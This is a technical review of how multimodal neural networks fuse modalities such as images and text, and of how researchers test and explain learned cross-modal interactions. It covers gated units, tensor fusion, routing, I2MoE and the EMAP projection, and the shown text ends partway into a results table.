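# Explaining modality fusion and learned cross-modal correlations in multimodal neural networks

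## What fusion is and why it hides how a prediction is made

A multimodal neural network takes in two or more kinds of data and produces one output from them. Each kind of data, such as photographs, text, recorded speech or a table of blood-test results, is called a modality. A hospital model may combine a chest X-ray with the patient's age and vital signs, and a moderation model may combine a picture with the sentence posted under it. Engineers build such networks because one modality often contains information that another lacks. Joining the modalities is called fusion, and a fusion scheme is the choice of where in the network to join them and which operation to use.

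A network with a single modality is already hard to explain, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by a person. Fusion also makes it hard to tell which inputs a prediction depends on. When a model labels a captioned photo correctly, the label may depend on the photo alone, the caption alone, or a relation between them that neither contains. *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha, 2021) identifies this interplay of differently formatted sources as the reason explanation becomes a key concern for multimodal data. It also points out that models built to answer questions about images often rely on cues in the question and biases in the data, and depend very little on the image. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how, or whether, a model combines its inputs.

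### Layers, tokens and attention

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), computes weighted sums of its entries and puts the results through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are set by training. The software compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight a little to reduce the error. A modality's encoder is the part of the network that turns that modality into a vector or a sequence of vectors.

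Many current multimodal models are transformers, which process sequences of tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and an image token is usually a small square patch. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) cuts images of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which makes 256 tokens per image. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back. One part of the layer works on each token separately, and the other part, attention, moves information between tokens. For a given token, attention weights each token it may draw on by how well learned projections of the two vectors match, then adds the weighted mix to the given token's stream. In models that generate text, a token usually draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

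### One classifier built in three ways

For example, a classifier that detects sarcasm in social-media posts might receive a photo of a flooded street captioned "Perfect weather for a barbecue".

In late fusion, two complete networks process the image and the text separately. The image network gives the photo a sarcasm score of 0.2, the text network gives the caption 0.1, and a fixed rule averages the two to 0.15. The classifier misses the sarcasm, which lies in the clash between the photo and the caption, because neither network receives both. Since the combining rule is known, anyone can calculate how much each modality contributed to the final score. But how each network arrived at its own score is as obscure as in any other deep network.

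Krones, Marikkar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Review of Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches in Healthcare* that late fusion easily handles patient records missing one modality, but cannot model relationships between modalities. The second claim is a bit too strong. It is true of sums and averages, but their definition of late fusion also includes an auxiliary model trained on the separate outputs, which can respond to a combination of scores, such as one high and one low. That model still receives only the scores, which don't preserve details such as the flood and the barbecue.

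Even an explicit fusion rule can count the same evidence twice. Suppose another classifier decides whether a post reports a flood, and half of all posts do. The image network and the text network each estimate the odds at 4 to 1 in favour, or 80 per cent. If the two modalities are independent evidence, multiplying the odds is correct and gives 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if software wrote the caption from the photo alone, the caption adds no evidence and the odds should stay at 4 to 1. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct 80 per cent in that case, but it also gives 80 per cent when the evidence is independent, which is too low. The two scores are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine which rule to use.

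Intermediate fusion joins the modalities partway through the network. For example, an image encoder turns the photo into 500 numbers, and a text encoder turns the caption into another 500. The network lays the two vectors end to end and passes the result through further layers to produce the score. Other designs multiply the vectors entry by entry or take all the pairwise products. The further layers can detect the clash between flood and barbecue. The numbers that came from the photo are still identifiable in the joint vector, but not after the next layer, where each new number is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of all 1,000. Krones and colleagues distinguish intermediate fusion by the fact that training also sends the error back through the encoders. The captions therefore influence what the image encoder learns, and it may, for instance, stop recording what the captions already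 supply.

In early fusion, the photo's patches and the caption's words enter one transformer as a single sequence, and attention can mix them from the first layer on. One can still identify the token for "barbecue" at layer 20, but by then its vector may have absorbed information from the patches over twenty layers. Because every layer processes both modalities, removing one to see what it does disturbs the processing of both.

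Some evidence suggests that this least transparent arrangement also performs well. Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020), in *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, trained a network to recognise a digit from a noisy handwritten image and a noisy recording of the spoken word. They forced certain weights to zero to control whether the two streams met in the first layer, in the second, or only in the fully connected layers at the end. At the noise levels they tested, joining in the first layer worked at least as well as joining at the end. Digits are an easy task, as they acknowledge, and the result may not carry over to large models. The more separated versions are the early-fusion network with some connections removed, so whatever makes them easier to explain comes from removing those connections.

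### The same names for different things

Researchers disagree on what "early", "intermediate" and "late" fusion mean. For Krones and colleagues, early fusion includes joining features that separate models have already extracted, as long as training never adjusts those models. If training does adjust them, the same architecture goes by a different name. Barnum and colleagues called the existing vocabulary "unfortunate" because it did not account for joining the inputs before any substantial feature extraction. Li and Tang (2024), in *Multimodal Alignment and Fusion*, use other names for the model structures they illustrate. In two-tower models, a simple operation such as a dot product joins two separate vectors; in two-leg models, a fusion network joins them; and in one-tower models, a single network processes both inputs.

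The terms are most confusing for models that attach an image encoder to a large language model, a transformer trained to continue text. Shukor and colleagues (2025) call this design late fusion and reserve "early" for models with almost no parameters specific to one modality. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use this design throughout, but they call fusion early if images are in the training data from the first step and late if images are added after a period of text-only training. The same architecture is therefore late fusion in the 2025 paper, either early or late in the 2026 paper, and intermediate if classified by where the streams join.

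Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found early fusion slightly ahead at small sizes, with the gap closing as the models grew. Liew and colleagues found that early fusion does relatively better as models grow, because late fusion's advantage on image data shrinks roughly with the square root of model size while its disadvantage on text stays constant. Both can be true, even though they look like opposite findings about scale, because they concern two different decisions.

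### Four questions about one prediction

"Why did the model say that?" breaks up into several questions once there is more than one modality. For the flooded street and its caption they are:

1. Which modality mattered: did the label depend more on the photo or on the caption?
2. Which parts of it mattered: the water, the parked cars, the word "perfect"?
3. How did the network combine them: did it add up two separate impressions, or respond to the mismatch?
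4. Which links between modalities has it learned: does anything inside it connect pictures of floods with words about weather?

*Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023), lists two challenges, finding the most influential modality and finding the salient features in each modality. It treats explaining the fusion scheme as a separate task that serves two purposes, understanding the overall inference procedure and understanding the cross-modal correlations the model has learned. These purposes are distinct because a network can learn a correlation that plays no part in a given prediction.

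Answering the easier questions does not answer the harder ones. An explanation that gives the photo and the caption half the credit each could fit a model that adds two scores or one that multiplies them. A heatmap over the flood water and a highlighted word do not show whether the network related the two. Yet most of the effort has gone into the easier questions. In their table of the main methods, Rodis and colleagues label only two works "fusion", compared with well over a dozen based on attention, and they report that explanations are usually evaluated separately for each modality. More recently, *A survey on multimodal explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Metta, Monreale and Rinzivillo, 2026) sorts 155 publications from 2018 to 2025 partly by fusion strategy. It finds that 48 per cent of the field's applications are in healthcare, and that public code and evaluation with human participants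 remain limited.

### Additive models and interactions

The question of how a network combines its inputs has a precise core. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model multimodally additive if its score for a caption c and a photo p splits into one function per modality:

f(c, p) = g(c) + h(p)

The functions g and h can be arbitrarily complex, even deep networks, but an additive model has no term that depends on both inputs together. A given photo therefore contributes the same amount to the score whatever its caption. A model whose score cannot be written as a sum of g and h is interactive, and the part of the score that no such sum can express is the cross-modal interaction.

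Where a model's streams join does not determine whether the model is additive. Hessel and Lee's standard example of an additive model is a linear model trained on concatenated text and image vectors. A weighted sum over the concatenated vector equals a weighted sum over the text part plus a weighted sum over the image part, so the modalities don't interact, even though a diagram of the model appears to show a joint representation. We therefore can't tell from a wiring diagram whether a network that could combine its modalities actually does.

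Two toy tasks show the difference exactly. In both, the caption and the photo are each represented by 0 or 1 (say, whether the caption is cheerful and whether the photo shows bad weather), and all four pairs are equally frequent. The right answer is 1 in the AND task only when both inputs are 1, and in the XOR ("exclusive or") task only when exactly one is. The last two columns give the additive function closest to each task in squared error.

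| Caption | Photo | AND | XOR | Closest sum for AND | Closest sum for XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

No additive model can solve XOR, however many layers g and h have. Suppose one could, answering 1 whenever its score exceeds some threshold T. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) must then score above T, so g(0) + h(1) and g(1) + h(0) add up to more than 2T. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) must score at most T, so g(0) + h(0) and g(1) + h(1) add up to at most 2T. But both totals equal g(0) + g(1) + h(0) + h(1), which cannot be both more than 2T and at most 2T. An additive model can get at most three of the four pairs right.

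AND is a subtler case and perhaps more important in practice. Its answers, treated as numbers, contain an interaction, because even the closest additive score misses every row by 0.25. Yet an additive score with a threshold of 0.5 gets all four answers right. A classifier can therefore be perfect on AND without any cross-modal interaction in its score, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has one.

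Hessel and Lee tested a larger relative of XOR. They drew pairs of random vectors with 100 entries, discarded pairs whose dot product was close to zero, and labelled the rest by the sign of the dot product. With a single entry of +1 or −1 in each vector, this is XOR with the answers swapped. Random projections then turned one vector into a "visual" input with 2,000 features and the other into a "textual" input with 1,000. A linear model, which is additive, reached 52.8 per cent accuracy on test data, where guessing gives 50. A small feed-forward network reached 99.0 per cent, and a support vector machine that uses products of features reached 99.6.

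### Shared information, and how a correlation differs from an interaction

Additivity is a property of a model, while redundancy, uniqueness and synergy describe the information that the inputs carry about the answer. Redundancy is information that both modalities carry, uniqueness is information that only one carries, and synergy is information that appears only when the two are taken together. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives examples: a smile that accompanies an overtly funny joke is redundant with it, medical sensors designed to measure different things each provide unique information, and sarcasm conveyed by a mismatch between words and manner is synergy. XOR is pure synergy, because the caption or the photo alone leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, but together they determine it. In AND, a caption of 0 determines the answer and a caption of 1 leaves it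 open, so each input alone gives partial information. Measuring redundancy, uniqueness and synergy in bits requires further definitions, on which researchers have not agreed.

Redundancy and synergy are easily confused with the everyday idea that two modalities "go together". *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes connections between modalities, which exist in the data themselves, from interactions, which arise only when something processes the modalities together and produces a response. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (2026) keeps the same distinction. A correlation is a connection, so measuring one requires no prediction task. For example, canonical correlation analysis, which Li and Tang trace to Harold Hotelling in 1936, uses no labels and finds one weighted sum of the image features and one weighted sum of the text features that rise and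 fall together as closely as possible.

Correlation and interaction between modalities can each occur without the other. In the XOR data, the caption and the photo are uncorrelated because all four pairs are equally frequent, but the answer depends entirely on their interaction. In a collection where every photo of a dog has the word "dog" in its caption, the correlation is perfect, but a classifier can label every post correctly without any interaction, by adding an image score to a text score or by ignoring the photo. A large network trained on such a collection may well learn to represent dog pictures and the word "dog" in similar ways. Finding that similarity inside the network shows that it has learned a link. To find out whether the link affects a particular prediction, one has to change something and see whether the output changes.

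## Fusion rules that can be read directly, 2005 to 2026

If fusion hides the role of each modality, one remedy is to make the fusion step itself readable. The encoders stay opaque, but the numbers that control fusion, such as weights or gates, are supposed to be interpretable on their own. How interpretable they are depends mostly on the fusion operation. *Multimodal Intelligence* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) sorts fusion methods by operation because then-recent models had become hard to classify by the stage at which they fuse modalities.

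### Weighted scores and votes

The simplest readable rule is late fusion with a weight for each modality's score instead of a plain average:

s = w_v s_v + w_t s_t

where s_v is the image network's score and s_t the text network's. A vote is cruder still: each network names a class and the most common class wins.

Even here a weight can be misleading, because it doesn't show how much the score it multiplies varies. A plot in *Early versus Late Fusion in Semantic Video Analysis* (Snoek, Worring and Smeulders, 2005) happens to illustrate this. It shows news clips' scores for the concept "road", with visual scores below about 0.035 and text scores up to 1. In a sum with equal weights, the text score could change the result nearly thirty times as much as the visual score.

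Their experiment used 184 hours of American television news and 20 concepts. The visual features were the shares of the picture covered by 18 categories such as sand or sky, and the text features counted spoken words associated with the concept. For early fusion, they joined the features and trained one support vector machine. For late fusion, they trained one machine per modality and a third on the two machines' output probabilities, so the final step was learned and was not necessarily a weighted sum. Late fusion did better on 14 concepts, by at most 0.1 in average precision (which is 1 when every correct clip ranks above every wrong one). Early fusion did better on the other 6, by as much as 0.3 for stock quotes. The comparison slightly favours late fusion, because its third machine was trained on held-out data that early fusion did not use.

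Late fusion reduced each clip to two scores, so Snoek and colleagues could see where it failed. For stock quotes, nearly 40 misjudged clips clustered where both scores were close to 0. This shows that the failure was in the last step, but not why both scores were so low.

### A gate for each feature

A fixed weight treats every input alike, although a poster may be informative for one film and useless for the next. Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, let the network compute a new weight for each input. With an image vector x_v and a text vector x_t, their gated multimodal unit computes

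h_v = tanh(W_v x_v)
h_t = tanh(W_t x_t)
z = σ(W_z [x_v, x_t])
h = z h_v + (1 − z) h_t

The matrices W are learned, tanh squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, σ squashes them into 0 to 1, and the square brackets join the two vectors end to end. Each feature has its own gate z. If the image feature is 0.5, the text feature −0.5 and the gate 0.8, the output is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and a reader would say that the image dominated. With three or more modalities, each one gets a separate gate and the unit adds up the gated features, so the gates no longer have to add up to 1. *Towards Intelligent Speech Assistants in Operating Rooms* (2024) uses this version to combine three microphone channels.

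Arevalo and colleagues tested whether a gate selects the right modality by generating data in which a hidden switch determined which of two inputs carried the answer and which was noise. They trained a single gated unit without giving it the switch's value. Over 1,000 runs, the unit beat logistic regression, an additive model, 370 times and tied in the rest. The gate's correlation with the hidden switch was 1.

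The results on real data were less clear. The researchers trained the unit to predict film genres from posters and plot summaries, using 25,959 films and 23 genres, and counted how often the gates favoured the poster. The plot usually dominated, but the poster had more influence for genres such as animation and family films. The researchers considered this consistent with the scores of single-modality models. That holds for animation, where the poster alone scored 0.61 and the plot alone 0.43 (on the F-score, which balances missed genres against false ones and is at best 1). For family films, however, the plot alone did better, at 0.50 against 0.46. The count also covers only a subset of gates, chosen because they were informative about the predictions. A layer has as many gates as features, and the researchers tried sizes from 64 to 512, so "the gate" for a prediction is an average over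 many gates.

### Products of features

Gates set the balance between modalities but don't represent their interaction separately. *Tensor Fusion Network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Zadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2017) represents it separately by multiplication. The paper's motivating example is the sentence "This movie is sick", which is praise when the speaker smiles and criticism when the speaker frowns.

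The network appends a 1 to each modality's vector and multiplies every entry of each vector by every entry of the others, an operation known as the outer product. With one number per modality, say l for language, v for vision and a for sound, the vectors are (l, 1), (v, 1) and (a, 1), and the product has eight entries:

l, v, a, lv, la, va, lva, 1

For l = 2, v = 3 and a = −1, the terms l, v, a, lv, la, va, lva and 1 equal 2, 3, −1, 6, −2, −3, −6 and 1. Without the appended 1s, the single-modality terms and the pairs would disappear, leaving only lva.

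If the network then took a weighted sum of these entries, each weight could be read directly. The XOR task, which no additive model can solve, would need three terms, because caption + photo − 2 × caption × photo gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible inputs. But the Tensor Fusion Network passes the entries through two more layers of 128 units each, which mix the terms again, so one can tell where a product enters the network but not how it affects the output.

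Multiplying features from two modalities also doesn't isolate their interaction. In the AND task, the answer is exactly caption × photo, yet an additive function captures much of it. If a visual feature stays close to 1 in nearly every clip, its product with a language feature is almost a copy of the language feature. A large weight on a "joint" term may therefore reflect mostly one modality.

Zadeh and colleagues tested the terms by removing groups of them, using 2,199 clips of film reviews from YouTube. The full network classified 77.1 per cent correctly as positive or negative. Without the three-way terms, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, or at most about 40 clips, to 75.3 per cent. That was almost the same as the 75.2 per cent for a network that simply joined the vectors. Language alone reached 74.8 per cent. This is evidence that the terms helped the network overall, but it does not show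 how they affected any one prediction.

Their explanation of a single case is weaker. A reviewer frowns while saying "You can't even tell funny jokes", which annotators rated −1.8 on a scale from −3 to 3. The full network predicted −1.66 and the joined-vector network −0.84. They attributed the full network's closer prediction to an interaction between the words and the frown, but the vision-only model predicted −1.76, which is even closer to the annotators' rating.

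The table of products also grows very fast. Vectors of 128, 32 and 32 numbers produce 129 × 33 × 33 = 140,481 entries, and a fourth modality with 32 numbers would raise this to 4.6 million. *Multimodal Relational Tensor Network for Sentiment and Emotion Classification* (2018) concludes that the method is realistic only for small interaction spaces.

### From a fusion graph to routing

In 2018 Zadeh and colleagues introduced the dynamic fusion graph together with CMU-MOSEI, a collection of 23,454 video clips. The graph has a node for each modality and for each combination of modalities. Each combination node is a small network that receives the outputs of the nodes for its parts, each multiplied by a strength. The model computes these strengths separately for every clip, so one can see which connections were strong for a given clip. However, language can reach the output either directly or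 through the language-vision and three-way nodes, so no single strength gives its total contribution. In *Multimodal Routing* (2020), Tsai, Ma and colleagues objected that the design does not separate the contributions of single modalities from those of combinations.

Their own model starts from seven features: one for text, one for sound, one for vision, three for the pairs and one for all three together. Each is a vector of 64 numbers, and each comes with an activation p_i between 0 and 1. For every label, such as "happy", the model also keeps a vector that they call a concept. It compares each feature with each concept, turns the similarities into routing weights r_ij, recomputes the concepts as weighted sums of the features, and does this twice. The score of label j is then

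score_j = Σ_i p_i r_ij o_jᵀ(f_i W_ij)

where f_i is the feature and W_ij and o_j are learned. The score is an exact sum of seven contributions, which neither the tensor network nor the fusion graph offers.

On CMU-MOSEI, where the labels run from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive), the average weights were far from the 0.143 that an even split over seven labels would give. The weight for sound alone went mainly to −3, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 0.75, and the weight for the text-sound pair went mainly to 3, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.90. Tsai and colleagues write that the model relies on text for neutral clips, but in their table text is most strongly tied to −2 (0.35 to 0.51), ahead of neutral (0.19 to 0.33). The intervals are surprisingly wide. By the paper's formula, an interval from 0.53 to 0.75 can come from no more than about 80 values.

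A feature's routing weights add up to 1 over the labels, so 0.43 for text at −2 means that 43 per cent of the text feature's weight goes to that label, not that 43 per cent of the evidence for −2 comes from text. The reported weights leave out the last factor in the formula, o_jᵀ(f_i W_ij), which can be negative, so a feature with a large weight may lower the score.

Among the emotion labels, the text-sound pair has its largest weight on surprise, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.62. Tsai and colleagues present the pair as the feature the model identified for predicting surprise. But surprise is rare in the data, and they report elsewhere in the paper that every model they compared always predicted "not surprise". Since the model never detects surprise, the large weight can't describe how it does so.

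### Experts named after kinds of information

Xin, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *I2MoE*, label the parts by the kind of information they should use. For two modalities the model has four sub-networks, or experts: one for what only the first modality tells, one for what only the second tells, one for redundancy and one for synergy. Each makes its own prediction ŷ_i. A further small network computes a weight w_i for each expert from the input, and the final prediction is

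ŷ = Σ_i w_i ŷ_i

With n modalities there are n + 2 experts, one for each modality plus one for synergy and one for redundancy. All of them receive every modality and train together, so only an extra training loss makes them differ. During training, the model runs each expert again with one modality's vector replaced by random numbers. The expert for the first modality should give a very different output when that modality is replaced, and nearly the same output when the second is replaced. The synergy expert's output should change whichever modality is replaced, and the redundancy expert's should stay the same.

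An expert can satisfy its loss without doing what its name describes. An additive score g(c) + h(p) also changes when either input is replaced, so the synergy expert need not contain any interaction. A redundancy expert that always gave the same answer would satisfy its loss perfectly. Only the ordinary prediction loss discourages this, and it applies to the weighted total rather than to each expert. The extra loss that encourages experts to specialise had a weight of only 0.01 in training for MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records used to predict death within a year, compared with 0.5 for the Alzheimer's data and the film genres.

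The weights differed between datasets. They were nearly even for Alzheimer's diagnosis and for sentiment in film reviews, varied widely between patients in MIMIC-IV, and favoured the screenshot expert for classifying app designs from screenshots and wireframes. For one animated film, the image expert and the redundancy expert gave positive scores for "animation" and received the higher weights, while the synergy expert's score was negative. Xin and colleagues showed the weights for 20 films to 15 people, who rated them as mostly or completely making sense about 70 per cent of the time. These ratings measure plausibility, since a weight can look sensible to someone who has seen the poster even if the expert uses something else.

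### What legibility costs

Designers usually compare a readable model with the most similar ordinary one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the first row, which gives the F-score. MulT (Multimodal Transformer) mixes modalities through attention.

| Readable design | Counterpart | Task | Readable | Counterpart's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated unit | Joined vectors | Film genres | 0.617 | 0.597 |
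| Tensor fusion | Joined vectors | Positive or negative review | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| Routing | MulT | Seven levels of sentiment | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| Routing | MulT | Recognising happiness | 87.3 | 90.7 |
| I2MoE | MulT | Alzheimer's diagnosis | 65.1 | 59.6 |
| I2MoE | MulT | Death within a year | 69.8 | 72.4 |

Fusion rules that can be read directly do not consistently reduce accuracy, and plain late fusion performs nearly as well. Averaging the two models' probabilities scored 0.604 on the film genres, slightly above joined vectors, but did worse when the measure gave rare genres equal weight.

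The gains are not simply due to network size. Zadeh and colleagues enlarged their joined-vector network to the size of the tensor network and saw no real improvement. When Xin and colleagues removed the specialisation loss but kept the experts, accuracy on Alzheimer's diagnosis fell to 58.7, below that of plain MulT. They attribute the drops in accuracy on MIMIC-IV to the dataset's imbalance, because a model that leans less towards the more common outcome loses accuracy but ranks patients better. This explanation fits some of their variants, but in the pairing with MulT the ranking measure barely moved, from 68.79 to 68.81.

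The extra computation is the clearer drawback. I2MoE has four to six times as many parameters as MulT, and each training epoch took about 2 to 15 times as long, depending on the dataset.

### Does a readable weight explain the model?

If a gated unit passes 90 per cent of a photo feature for the flooded street, the gate doesn't show whether that feature responds to the water, the grey sky or a news agency's watermark. The encoder determines that before the gate is applied. Routing and I2MoE have a further problem, because the encoder behind a "text-sound" feature receives both modalities and may pass on only the text.

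The gate also depends on both inputs. If the photo feature is 0.6 and the caption feature is 0, a caption that sets the gate to 0.9 gives an output of 0.54, while one that sets it to 0.6 gives 0.36. The gate gives the photo more weight in both cases, but the difference between the outputs comes entirely from the caption.

The scale of a fusion weight is also ambiguous. Vectors need the same number of elements in a matching order before they can be added, and Zhang and colleagues note that a trained layer can provide this. If that layer is linear, training could double its weights and halve the fusion weight without changing any prediction.

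Redundancy between modalities makes gate values even harder to interpret. If both modalities yield the same feature value x, then z x + (1 − z) x = x for every z, so the data cannot determine the gate value z. Suppose two networks score photos and captions, and the two scores are equal on all the training data. Weighting the photo and caption scores 0.5 and 0.5 then gives the same predictions as weighting them 0.9 and 0.1. Training may end with either pair, depending on factors such as the random starting values. The two pairs can still give different predictions on new data. If a mislabelled photo scores 0.9 and its caption 0.1, the first pair gives 0.5 and the second 0.82. The weights correctly describe the model's last step, but they are not evidence that the photo was more informative.

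The designers can reasonably reply that their weights take part in computing the prediction, whereas a method applied afterwards only approximates the model from outside. Tsai and colleagues add that the standard methods of that kind were designed to detect contributions from single modalities, not combinations. Arevalo and colleagues also showed a gate recovering the true source of the answer, but in their synthetic data one input was always noise, so there was no redundancy and the right gate was well determined.

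In the *I2MoE* ablations, replacing the input-dependent weights with one fixed set lowered performance on Alzheimer's diagnosis by 5.8 points, so the weights matter for that task. On the film reviews, however, the best single expert came within 0.6 points of the full model. Setting that expert's weight to 1 and all the others to 0 would give a completely different explanation with almost no loss of accuracy.

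## Testing whether a model combines modalities at all, 2016 to 2026

A fusion weight describes how a network combines its inputs, but the network may not need both of them. Researchers can test this without examining the network's internals by withholding or swapping one input and counting how many answers are still right. They first did this systematically in visual question answering, where a model receives a photo and a question about it. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version of the task in *VQA*, with about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. They expected a successful system would typically need a detailed understanding of the image.

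### Right answers without the photo

Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, tested this expectation with a very simple network that takes an image, a question and one candidate answer, and predicts whether the three belong together. They trained it on Visual7W, where each question has four options and people wrote the wrong ones, then trained it again with some inputs withheld.

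| Inputs | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Options only | 52.9 |
| Options and question | 58.5 |
| Options and image | 63.8 |
| Options, question and image | 67.1 |

Guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy, and people reach 96 per cent. Without the photo, the network still beat an earlier attention model that received the photo and scored 55.6 per cent. Given only the answer options, the network got 74.3 per cent of the "when" questions right, because some answers are more common than others.

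The best version of this method used the image and gained 8.6 points from it, so Hessel and Lee overstated a little when they later described it as a method that "broke" an early challenge while ignoring the image entirely. The gain was smaller on questions about colours and shapes, where the image should matter most. On those, the full network reached about 57 per cent and the version without the image 52.

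In a perhaps more telling transfer test, Jabri and colleagues trained the network on the VQA data and tested it on Visual7W. The accuracy of the version given the options and image fell from 63.8 to 29.4 per cent, barely above guessing, although both datasets take their photos from the same source. The network had evidently learned mostly the answer patterns of one dataset.

### Two photos for every question

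In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) counted how often the opening words of a question predicted its answer in the VQA data. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" to 39 per cent of those starting "How many". Answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a" would score 87 per cent on those questions. The question writers could see the photo, so they mostly asked about objects that were in it, such as a clock tower.

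Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers to each question separately, because a model could still use the link between a question's wording and its usual answer even if "yes" and "no" were equally common overall. They showed a worker the question, its answer and 24 photos similar to the original, and asked the worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photo. The resulting dataset, VQA 2.0, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

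A model that receives only the question must give the same answer for both photos, so it gets one of them wrong. The balance is incomplete because workers found no suitable photo for 22 per cent of the questions (few photos show a banana that isn't yellow), and for about 9 per cent the new photo turned out to have the same answer as the original.

A question-only model trained and tested on the original data scored 48.2 per cent, and the 2016 challenge winner scored 60.4. On the balanced test questions, the same trained models scored 41.4 and 54.2. Retraining on a balanced set of the original size raised the winner's score to 56.1 but the question-only model's only to 41.5. The advantage from having the image grew from 12.2 points to 14.6, and it reached 16.1 when both models were trained on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large.

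*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) then introduced VQA-CP, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. All the existing models tested performed significantly worse on it, and two of them swapped places in the ranking.

Balancing makes it harder for a model to succeed with the question alone, but it does not by itself force the model to combine the question with the photo. An additive model can still give two photos different answers to the same question. It fails, however, when two questions have opposite answers on the same two photos, such as "Is it raining?" and "Is it dry?", because this is the XOR task again. Accuracy on a balanced dataset is only indirect evidence of whether a trained model solves such cases through interaction or does well on the other cases.

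### Taking the interaction out of a trained model

Hessel and Lee's method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), replaces a trained model's scores with those of the closest additive model and then measures accuracy again. It works in four steps:

1. Take N pairs of text and image, usually from the test data.
2. Run the model on every text with every image, which gives an N by N table of scores with the real pairs on the diagonal.
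3. Compute the mean of each row (one text with all images), the mean of each column (one image with all texts) and the grand mean of the table.
4. Replace the score of text i with image j by

f̂(t_i, v_j) = row mean i + column mean j − grand mean

One of the paper's equations has a plus sign before the grand mean, but the algorithm and the worked example subtract it. The row mean and the column mean each include the grand mean, so it must be subtracted once to avoid counting it twice. For a model with several classes, EMAP treats each class's score separately.

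The paper's example has three posts and a single score, where a positive number means "yes":

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Column mean | 0.2 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

The first real pair's score changes from −1.3 to −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The other two scores change from 3.0 to 2.1 and from 0.7 to 0.5. All three labels stay the same.

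To see why no additive model comes closer, let e_ij be what is left over when the new score is subtracted from the old one. In every row the leftovers sum to zero, because the old and the new scores have the same row mean, and the same holds for every column. Any other additive model differs from EMAP's by some amount a_i for each text plus some amount b_j for each image. Its total squared error is

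Σ (e_ij − a_i − b_j)² = Σ e_ij² + Σ (a_i + b_j)²

The cross terms vanish because each a_i multiplies the sum of a row of leftovers, each b_j multiplies the sum of a column, and all these sums are zero. The second sum can't be negative, so any scores other than EMAP's fit worse. Moving a constant from the text function to the image function changes neither the scores nor the error. Hessel and Lee prove the same result by showing that the error is convex and solving for its minimum.

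The error covers all N² pairs, not just the real ones. If it covered only the real pairs and no text occurred twice, the text function could fit perfectly by assigning each text the model's score for its own pair, while the image function stayed at zero.

### XOR and AND after projection

The two toy tasks from the first section show what EMAP can and can't detect. If a model solves XOR, each row and column of its output table averages 0.5, as does the whole table. EMAP therefore gives every pair the same score, 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and accuracy falls from four out of four to two.

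For a model that outputs the right answer to AND, the row means are 0 and 0.5, the column means are the same, and the grand mean is 0.25. The pair (1, 1) gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, the two mixed pairs get 0.25, and (0, 0) gets −0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, these sums give the right labels, so accuracy doesn't change even though the original model was not additive.

A model whose accuracy is unchanged after EMAP can therefore still have cross-modal interactions, but its labels on these data don't depend on them. The part of the scores that EMAP removes is more informative, making up all of the variation around the mean in XOR's scores and a third of it in AND's. Hessel and Lee report mainly accuracy and similar measures, whereas InterSHAP, a later score based on Shapley values, measures the size of the interaction.

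### What EMAP found

Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on their synthetic dot-product data, where it should lower accuracy. The feed-forward network fell from 99.0 to 53.8 per cent, close to guessing. They then applied EMAP to LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images with text, using random samples of 500 questions. Its accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5 per cent on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3 to 41.0 per cent on GQA, another balanced dataset. Always giving the most common answer scores 23.4 per cent on VQA 2.0 and 18.1 per cent on GQA. So LXMERT combines the question with the photo, and its accuracy after EMAP is about the same as that of older models that receive only the question.

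They also used seven tasks that were built from social-media posts and had not been balanced. For each task, they trained a linear model, which is additive, and several models that can represent interactions. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking.

| Task | Measure | Linear model | Best interactive model | The same after EMAP |
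| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram: author's intent | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
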